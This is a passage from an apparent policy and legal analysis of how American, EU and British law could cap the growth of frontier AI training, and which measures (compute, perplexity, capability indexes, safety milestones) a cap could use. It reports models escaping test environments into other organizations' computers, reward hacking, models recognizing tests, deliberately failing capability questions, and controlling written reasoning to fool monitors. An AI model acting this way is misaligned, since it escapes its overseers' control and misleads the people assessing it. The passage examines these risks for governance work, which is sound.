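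Binding commitments are the most likely route to an actual limit. A developer under pressure could offer to keep its next training run below 10²⁷ FLOP until outside testers approved its security, and the Commission could make that promise binding. Like an FTC settlement, this would be a level cap that applied only to the company that agreed to it.

None of this limits how fast the industry can scale up its models. The 10²⁵ figure is only a threshold, so if the Commission changed it to 10²⁴ or 10²⁶, nobody would have to train a smaller model.

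In July, the European Commission added a faster tool through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. A developer could object that the Act let the Commission write procedures for evaluations and fines, and that blocking models goes beyond procedure. The objection has some force, since the regulation cites the articles on those procedures as its basis.

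### The research exemption

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Anthropic's Claude reached three organizations because a testing partner had mistakenly left it connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent questions and is assessing the replies.

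The companies' obvious defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads the exclusion as covering both a model's initial training and its later refinement.

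A Commission official said in October that the Act does not apply during testing but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's text gives little apparent support for that answer when the model is unreleased, because it defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a model that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone.

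The Commission could point out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the model involved was already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion ends once a model is on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a related argument, that the escapes show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

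Even if the Commission won completely, it would gain authority over how developers manage risk but not over the size of their training runs. If Apollo's reading is right, the EU would have to amend Article 2(8) or pass a separate law before it could limit training directly.

A compulsory wait before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one faces a different difficulty, because the Act's duties on models may not cover that use. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, says these duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would argue that research on its next model is such a use. The Commission could reply that the use is essential to a product because the next model will be one.

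### Whether the EU could legislate a ceiling

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier", according to the legal news site Mondaq. Any resulting law would need a legal basis in the EU treaties, because the EU has only the powers its member states have given it.

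The most likely legal basis for a ceiling is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market by aligning national rules. The AI Act rests mainly on it, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites Article 114 in particular. But the article does not give the EU a general power to regulate business. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising, partly because forbidding cigarette advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in cafés did not help trade between member countries.

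The Court accepted something closer to a ceiling in *Vodafone* (2010). The EU had capped phone companies' charges for calls made abroad at 49 cents a minute, falling to 43 cents over two years. The Court upheld the caps because national governments were likely to impose different caps, which would have distorted the market.

A ban on selling a model in the EU if its training exceeded the limit would fit this case law well, especially if several countries were already planning their own limits. It would also reach American developers that train their models in the United States. A ban on training inside the EU, even for models that nobody will sell, has a weaker connection with trade. The EU has its own schedule for phasing down HFCs, but that law rests on the EU's environmental powers, which would not cover AI safety.

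The law would also have to be proportionate, meaning suited to its aim and no more restrictive than necessary. Judges usually defer to the legislature on technical matters unless a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on feeding animals an antibiotic that might make human infections harder to treat, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The EU may act before a danger is proven, as long as the danger is not purely hypothetical.

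Developers would argue that a power to order a halt would be less restrictive than a general limit and equally effective. But if testers cannot tell which models are dangerous until after training, a court would probably let the EU choose a general limit, provided the law required regular reviews.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, but governments have broad power to restrict it in the public interest. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court let the EU force a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to give rivals short news clips for no more than the cost of access. Greek law let officials block mass redundancies after considering such matters as "conditions in the labour market", but in *AGET Iraklis* (2016) the Court found those criteria too imprecise for employers to know when officials would refuse. A permit system for training runs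 would need clearer grounds for refusal.

### An EU body that sets a yearly limit

The EU has its own limits on delegation, which began with *Meroni* (1958). In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. The Court annulled the demand and held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, not the discretion to make economic policy.

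The Court applied this more generously in 2014. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Britain, then a member, argued that the agency had too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that national authorities had not adequately addressed. ESMA also had to weigh listed factors and consult another body, and its bans lapsed after three months unless renewed.

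Suppose the EU created a European Compute Authority to set the maximum yearly growth of training runs. A law telling it to choose "an appropriate balance between safety and innovation" would very probably be struck down, because striking that balance is economic policy. The law could instead use the safety formula suggested for Congress, which ties the growth rate to whether tests and containment still work. A judge could check the authority's choice against those conditions, so this version has a fair chance of being upheld.

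The Compute Authority's power would still go further than ESMA's, which was temporary and meant for emergencies, because it would restrict a whole industry every year. The court's legal adviser had argued that ESMA's power needed a different treaty article, which requires every member government to agree. The judges rejected that advice, but a broader power would revive the argument.

The EU could avoid most of this risk under *Meroni* by letting the authority recommend the number and the Commission adopt it. But the treaty lets the Commission change only "non-essential" parts of a law, so Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to write the purpose, the maximum rate and the conditions themselves.

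Changes would also be slow, because when the Commission changes the threshold, the AI Act gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Training compute has historically doubled about every six months, so the Commission would have to settle each year's limit well before the year began.

### Britain

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If Parliament banned training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a judge could at most declare the ban incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the ban would stay in force until Parliament changed it. Parliament could also let a minister set whatever limit seemed appropriate. Delegating power that broadly would be legally risky in the United States, and giving it to an EU agency would almost certainly be unlawful.

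But courts can annul what ministers and regulators do under an act. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court struck down a rule that denied civil legal aid to most people who had not lived in Britain for a year. The minister had power to remove types of legal service from the scheme, but the judges held that this power did not cover excluding a group of people. Likewise, a minister with power to adjust an AI limit "to take account of better algorithms" could not lower it to help a British company catch up.

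On judicial review, a court also asks whether the decision was rational and the procedure fair. Britain already limits its greenhouse gas emissions under the Climate Change Act 2008. An expert committee recommends a cap for each five-year period, a minister sets it, and both Houses of Parliament approve it. In 2022 the High Court found the government's plan for meeting the caps unlawful, because officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. A court could likewise find an AI limit unlawful if the minister set it without seeing the evidence for it.

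The Human Rights Act also protects property, including against ministers. The government may control how owners use their property, often without compensation, if it strikes a fair balance between their interests and the public's. In 2007 the country's highest court upheld a ban on hunting with dogs, although it reduced the value of some people's land and businesses. Sudden changes are legally riskier. In 2011 the government proposed to cut solar subsidies from a date before its own consultation ended, and the Court of Appeal later let companies claim for signed contracts they had lost. A minister who tightened a limit overnight could face similar claims over contracts for chips or computing time.

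No British minister currently has the power to impose a ceiling on AI compute or capability. In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make sweeping temporary regulations, but these lapse after 30 days and could at best support a brief halt. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none specializes in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

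The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has no legal power to demand a model or stop one. Its tests depend on developers' cooperation, and Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It proposed a new AI law covering development as well as use, an independent oversight body, stronger safeguards for automated decisions and a statutory basis for the institute. The proposals, as Mondaq reports them, do not include a ceiling, but they would create bodies that could later administer one. The government has promised an AI bill for some time but has not published a consultation. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the committee in October 2025 that the bill would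 probably be narrow.

### Who may set the number

The American, EU and British legislatures could each write a fixed schedule into law, though the EU's would need a clear link to the internal market. They differ more in how much discretion and independence they can give an expert body. American law allows an agency considerable discretion but lets the president dismiss the people who run it. EU law protects an agency's independence more easily but allows it less discretion. Britain could combine independence with wide discretion, as it did in 1998 when Parliament let a committee of the Bank of England set interest rates, although a later Parliament could take the power back.

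| Who sets the limit | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature, in a fixed schedule | Yes, subject to constitutional rights | Yes, if the law serves the internal market and is proportionate | Yes, and courts cannot annul it |
| The executive, year by year | Yes, if Congress supplies a guiding principle | Yes, within essential choices made by Parliament and the Council, either of which can object | Yes, within the words and purpose of the act |
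| An independent expert body | Doubtful, because the president can probably dismiss its members | Only under precise criteria, and more safely as an adviser | Yes, if Parliament says so |
| A court | No, except to apply a limit already in law | No, except to review the limit | No, except to review the decisions of ministers and regulators |

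## What the limit would measure: compute, capability, safety and productivity

A growth limit needs a unit of measurement, and much of what the limit can achieve depends on which unit is chosen. A good measure meets four conditions. First, developers can measure it before they break the limit, because a company cannot avoid a breach that it discovers only when the model is finished. Second, the figure means the same thing at every company. Third, companies cannot improve their figure without also reducing the danger. Fourth, the figure tracks the harm that legislators want to prevent, since otherwise the limit will restrict harmless models and allow dangerous ones. Speed, the measure used in limits for cars, meets all four conditions fairly well, but no measure of AI progress does.

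### Training compute

Compute nearly meets the first two conditions. A developer has to reserve chips months before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many FLOP the run will take, and a FLOP is much the same in any data centre. Compute is less closely linked to harm. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A level cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have let Anthropic train each of those models with more than ten times as much compute. McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

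A compute limit might still work if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 36 concerned pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps.

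About half of the 36 innovations would have fit under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half would have fit on a single server of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.5 million times less than 10²⁶. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they only made existing calculations run faster and could be checked without training a whole model.

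These caps are far stricter than any in the bills before Congress, because they would apply to a researcher's experiments as well as the final training run. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run would not have stopped any of this work.

Barnett's method has errors in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments and many of the larger, later tests, so the study undercounts the compute used. But researchers who were short of chips would have done the same work with less compute. The study also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all work on reinforcement learning. Compute requirements are rising too, by about 2.5-fold a year for the innovations that needed significant compute. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap on research at about that level might then slow progress.

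Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research.

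The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic may have made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This seriously challenges both METR's view of the cause and forecasts that the speed-up will reinforce itself. But compute remains a poor measure of progress on either explanation, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while the growth of its training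 compute did not speed up.

One fix is to count better algorithms as extra compute, as Nardo's "effective training footprint" does. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in "effective compute" between two models as how many times the older model's compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

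Effective compute is much closer to what supporters of a ceiling want to limit. But it is always an estimate, because nobody trains the comparison model with old algorithms and four times the chips. Engineers can run the comparison at a small scale, but some improvements help large models more than small ones. Two competent experts could disagree about whether the multiplier was three or five, and a company's liability might depend on the answer.

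### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to measure how well a model predicts text. Developers feed the model text it has not seen, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 3, or about 1.07. Perplexity itself is e^1.07, or 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely words. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

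In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, Pachocki gave the company's own scores, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. In terms of equally likely choices, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.2. According to Pachocki, these small drops came with new abilities. He says that GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

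Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. He set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out.

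Perplexity has two advantages as a measure. A better pretraining algorithm lowers it even if compute stays the same, so it captures much of the progress that a FLOP count misses. It also falls fairly smoothly during pretraining, so developers can track it. A company could forecast the final figure from smaller runs and stop before reaching the limit.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces their scores.

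| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training a model to a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss may also be capable.

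Mowshowitz noted that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning, so a regulator tracking only perplexity would have missed most of it. Perplexity has fallen steeply again since GPT-5.3 and may be informative now, but a statute would have to work in both kinds of period.

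Loss per token is also hard to compare directly across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,200 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 240. One company's software divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other's into 400. The loss per token is then 0.80 for the first model and 0.60 for the second, although neither predicts better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, and converting to bits, gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

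Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this correction when he published a score of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's models. His figure was directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code, which most rivals will never see. A regulator could make scores comparable across companies by using a secret official test set and scoring in bits per byte, though it would have to replace the text regularly.

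A ceiling would also change developers' incentives. They now want their models to predict well, but a company near the limit would want its model to predict the official text badly while staying good at everything else. It could leave similar text out of the training data, or finish pretraining early and do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about the second response because badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehave less than its smaller ones, so a limit that favoured small models with heavy reinforcement learning might make models less safe. Kaplan concedes that those results are hard to interpret, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's point that companies could use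 a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

Pachocki had already conceded several of these weaknesses, including the omission of reasoning, and added that no model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and that nobody knows the lowest possible figure. This unknown floor matters for a pace limit. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes a fifth. A rule allowing a fall of 0.05 a year could therefore be mild or very loose, and it would probably become looser as models approached the floor.

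### Capability indexes

A regulator could instead limit what finished models can do. Any single test is a poor basis for such a limit, because models soon get nearly everything right. Pachocki notes that the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tests on a common scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests.

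In its simplest form, the expected result is

share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together. Take a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 gets half the questions right, and a model at 160 gets 73%. A model at 190 gets 98.2% and a model at 200 gets 99.3%. The ten points between 150 and 160 are easy to see, while those between 190 and 200 could disappear behind a few badly worded questions. The index therefore works only as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests. Because the computer estimates everything together, new tests can also shift the scores of old models, so a law would have to say which version counts.

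The uncertainty in capability scores is large compared with any limit a regulator would want to enforce. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a capability score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the cap were 155, a regulator could not say with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

Growth rates are even harder to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. If a rule limited capability growth to 1.5 times its historical rate, the choice of method could determine whether Anthropic had broken it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth and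 could not determine a precise rate.

The other difficulty is that developers can forecast a score but learn the real one only by testing the model, when most of the training is over. An index therefore suits a rule about releasing a new model, or using it in research, better than a limit on training. A developer near the cap could also secretly train its model to fail some of the questions, and a model that recognizes a test might do so without being told to. Because the score is an average, a model that improved greatly at cyberattacks and nothing else might gain only a few points.

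The index is probably the best available summary of capability, but it is a poor basis for fines. It would be more useful for triggering closer examination or for checking whether a compute limit is still working.

### Automation, safety spending and estimates of risk

Many supporters of a ceiling fear AI that builds its own successors, so regulators could measure that process directly. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that Governor Newsom's government has recommended this to the state legislature, which returns on December 7. The proposal would create a legal authority to cap the compute that a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Such a cap would keep the advantages of a FLOP count while targeting the process that supporters fear. But someone would have to decide what counts as AI research, and the same agents may improve a customer's software and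 the company's training code on the same day.

A limit on the share of research that AI leads, or on how much it speeds the work up, would need a definition that does not yet exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes informal polls and interviews in which Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls that almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. The models themselves were improving about twice as fast. These figures can all be roughly right, because people who spend less time typing code are not necessarily discovering more. If a law limited "acceleration due to AI" without defining it, a company could choose whichever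 of these measures suited it.

Companies can also choose how to report a figure close to a trigger. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the same report and calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The private version also said it was plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. The public sentence was not a lie, but it would have read like a statement of compliance if legal duties had begun at 2.

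The share of compute spent on safety is easier to count, once the regulator has defined safety research. The AI Futures Project would use such a share to slow companies down, while *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) ties it to capability. Developers would spend a quarter of their compute on safety before a model reached 205 on Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post bases the 25% on the share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that goes on safety, and acknowledges that its link between index points and danger is a heavy simplification. A larger problem is that the share measures effort, so a company could comply faithfully for three years and still not understand its models.

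A limit on estimated risk, such as the 1% a month suggested by the AI Futures Project, applies directly to the harm, but risk is also the hardest number to check. If three companies each posed a true risk of 1% a month, the chance of 18 months without a catastrophe would be 58%. At 0.1% a month each, it would be 95%, and at 3%, it would be 19%. Eighteen months without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with all three levels of risk, and a regulator could not tell from that record whether its assessors had underestimated the risk tenfold.

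In a safety case, a developer argues that its model is safe and outside auditors judge the argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects safety cases to be hard to turn into an industry standard and warns that blocking only dangerous releases might slow companies too late.

### Productivity and price caps

Regulators have long experience with limits that adjust each year to expected progress. When Britain privatized its telephone company in 1984, the economist Stephen Littlechild designed a cap on its prices of the form "inflation minus X":

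new price limit = old price limit × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the yearly saving the regulator expects the company to pass on. Inflation already reflects productivity gains elsewhere, so X depends mainly on how much faster productivity grows in this industry than in the economy as a whole. If the regulator expects productivity to grow by 4% a year in telephones and 1% in the economy, X is about 3%. With inflation at 5%, the company may then charge up to £102 next year for a set of services that cost £100 this year. A company that cuts its costs faster than expected keeps the extra profit until the regulator resets X, usually after several years, so it has a reason to become more efficient.

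An AI regulator could borrow the subtraction. It would choose a target for effective compute and deduct the expected gain from better algorithms:

permitted growth in FLOP = target growth in effective compute − X

Suppose the target is 0.8 OOM a year. If algorithms improve enough to double the value of compute every nine months, algorithmic progress (X) is 0.4. That leaves 0.4 for FLOP, which may then grow 2.5-fold a year. Barnett cites a slightly faster estimate, under which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. X is then 0.48, and FLOP may grow 2.1-fold. If AI assistance raised X to 0.8, developers could not increase FLOP at all. Epoch AI already uses statistical methods to separate the contributions of software and compute to its index, and a regulator could start from those.

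The incentives do not carry over so well to AI. A telephone regulator is pleased when a company beats X, but an AI developer that beats X has built a more capable model than the limit was supposed to allow. Holding X fixed for several years would reward the research that undermines the limit, and resetting it often would give companies a reason to hide their best discoveries until after each review. A regulator using this formula would need frequent reviews and access to unpublished research.

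Congress might instead tie AI growth to productivity growth across the whole economy, on the theory that society should take on new AI only as fast as it can put it to use. The rule could allow training compute to grow by 0.1 OOM for each percentage point of growth in output per hour. If productivity grew by 2%, developers could increase training compute by 0.2 OOM, or 58%, which is Nardo's rate.

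National productivity figures are too slow to base a limit on. The US government publishes its first estimate more than a month after each quarter ends and then revises it. Businesses also take years to reorganize around a new technology, so this year's productivity partly reflects models that developers have already replaced.

Productivity statistics are also too indirect. Output per hour rises and falls for reasons unconnected with AI. It jumped in the spring of 2020, partly because lockdowns had removed many low-paid workers from the average, so the rule above would have loosened the limit because of a pandemic. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent does not affect the statistics until people use it for ordinary work. It is also unclear whether faster productivity growth should loosen or tighten the limit, since it could mean that society is absorbing AI well or that AI is advancing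 too quickly. Productivity data could help a legislature judge the benefits it gives up by slowing AI, but they are a poor basis for setting the limit.

Safety milestones are much more closely connected to the danger. A law could freeze the limit until developers' monitors pass a set test, and then let it rise by 0.5 OOM. Suppose a monitor must catch at least 99% of a model's attempts to sabotage its work. If the monitor catches all 300 attempts staged by testers, the testers can be 95% confident that it meets the standard on attempts of that kind. If it misses one, they would need a longer test. Such a law would give developers a commercial reason to improve their monitors, and the regulator could write the standard in advance.

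Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about perplexity, but both want a limit to take account of how well models can be monitored. Pachocki would make crossing a limit depend on better monitoring, and Kaplan wants direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, alongside a capability index and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Such tests could miss some sabotage, because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a staged test or think of a form of sabotage that the testers did not. Kaplan acknowledges that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to, which makes monitors that read this reasoning less reliable. A milestone based on these tests would have to change as models learned to defeat them.

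### How a court would review the number

If Congress wrote the number into the statute, a developer could challenge it only on constitutional grounds. If an agency chose it, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would let a court set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges applying this test ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons that fit it, not whether they would have picked the same number. *Loper Bright* did not change this test, because it concerned the meaning of statutes and not an agency's findings of fact.

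The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the rule because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held the withdrawal arbitrary because, even if detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags and had not discussed doing so. Under the decision, an agency must examine the relevant data, address the important parts of the problem and explain how the facts support its choice.

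*Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided less than three weeks earlier, is more favorable to regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Court upheld this because the commission had openly considered the uncertainty of that assumption and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The Court wrote that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

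Suppose the Commerce Department limits growth in training compute to 0.5 OOM a year. It would have to explain why it did not choose 0.1 or 1, though it would not have to prove that 0.5 is better than 0.45. Developers would cite Kaplan's table and METR's findings in court. If the department ignored reinforcement learning and better algorithms, it would repeat the road safety agency's mistake. It would have a good chance under *Baltimore Gas* if it admitted the gap, deducted a published estimate of algorithmic progress, and explained that it chose compute because companies can measure it in advance. A limit based on perplexity alone would be much harder to defend, because developers could point to a weaker model that it would have banned and a stronger one that it would have allowed.

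Courts have reviewed a figure of almost exactly this type. In 1997 the FCC set X at 6.5% for the price caps on local telephone companies. It estimated productivity gains at 6% and added half a point for consumers. In *United States Telephone Association v. FCC* (1999), the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had not adequately explained either part. The FCC had studies and a range of plausible figures, but it had not given good reasons for choosing 6% from that range. An AI regulator that picked X from estimates between 0.4 and 0.48 would need to explain why it chose that value.

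Secret evidence would be a bigger legal problem for a limit on AI than it was for telephones. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the same court objected that the EPA had set emission limits for cement plants using test results that the industry could not properly examine in time to comment. If the Commerce Department based its limit on a study like METR's, with most of the important evidence redacted, rival developers could make the same complaint. The department could publish summaries and let opposing lawyers and experts see the rest under a confidentiality order, but a limit based mainly on data that outsiders could not check would be vulnerable to challenge.

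A regulator's loss in court would not always end the limit. The D.C. Circuit left the FCC's 6.5% figure in use while the agency reconsidered it. If a court instead suspended an AI limit, developers would gain time that a later, better explained rule could not take back.

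## How a limit would be monitored and enforced

Even if courts uphold a limit, it will fail if nobody notices when a developer breaks it. Suppose Congress has enacted the safety formula and the Commerce Department has set the growth rate for 2029 at 0.5 OOM. Calder, a hypothetical developer, used 10²⁷ FLOP in its largest training run so far, so its next run may use up to about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Calder declares a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its own data centre. Without telling the regulator, it then rents 250,000 chips from a cloud company and uses another 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on reinforcement learning for the same model. The total is 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 50% over the limit.

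*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares enforcing a compute limit to collecting income tax. Employers withhold some tax before workers receive their wages, and auditors check the accounts later. A regulator would likewise need some controls that prevent unlawful runs and others that detect them afterwards. The United States has very few controls of either kind.

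### Registration and notice

New York and Illinois are setting up registers of large frontier developers, but no American register records a company's chips or its largest training run. A federal register would need to record both, because Calder's limit is a multiple of its last lawful training run.

Inspectors could check a declared run in two ways. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

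FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

where "weights" means those the model uses for each token. A model with 4.5 trillion such weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. If 500,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 62.5 days, the answer is the same. A company that falsified one set of records would have to falsify the other to match.

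American law doesn't require notice of a planned training run. The EU requires it for models that will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter system, in which the developer notifies its government before a large run and the cloud company checks that notice before it provides the chips. Under that system, Calder could not have rented its 250,000 chips without declaring the second run or lying about it.

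Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would instead let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on growth in capabilities or development inputs. Calder might therefore have to write down its own limit first.

The law would also have to define a training run so that Calder's two parts count together. Agreeing on a legal definition can take years. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

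### Finding the second run

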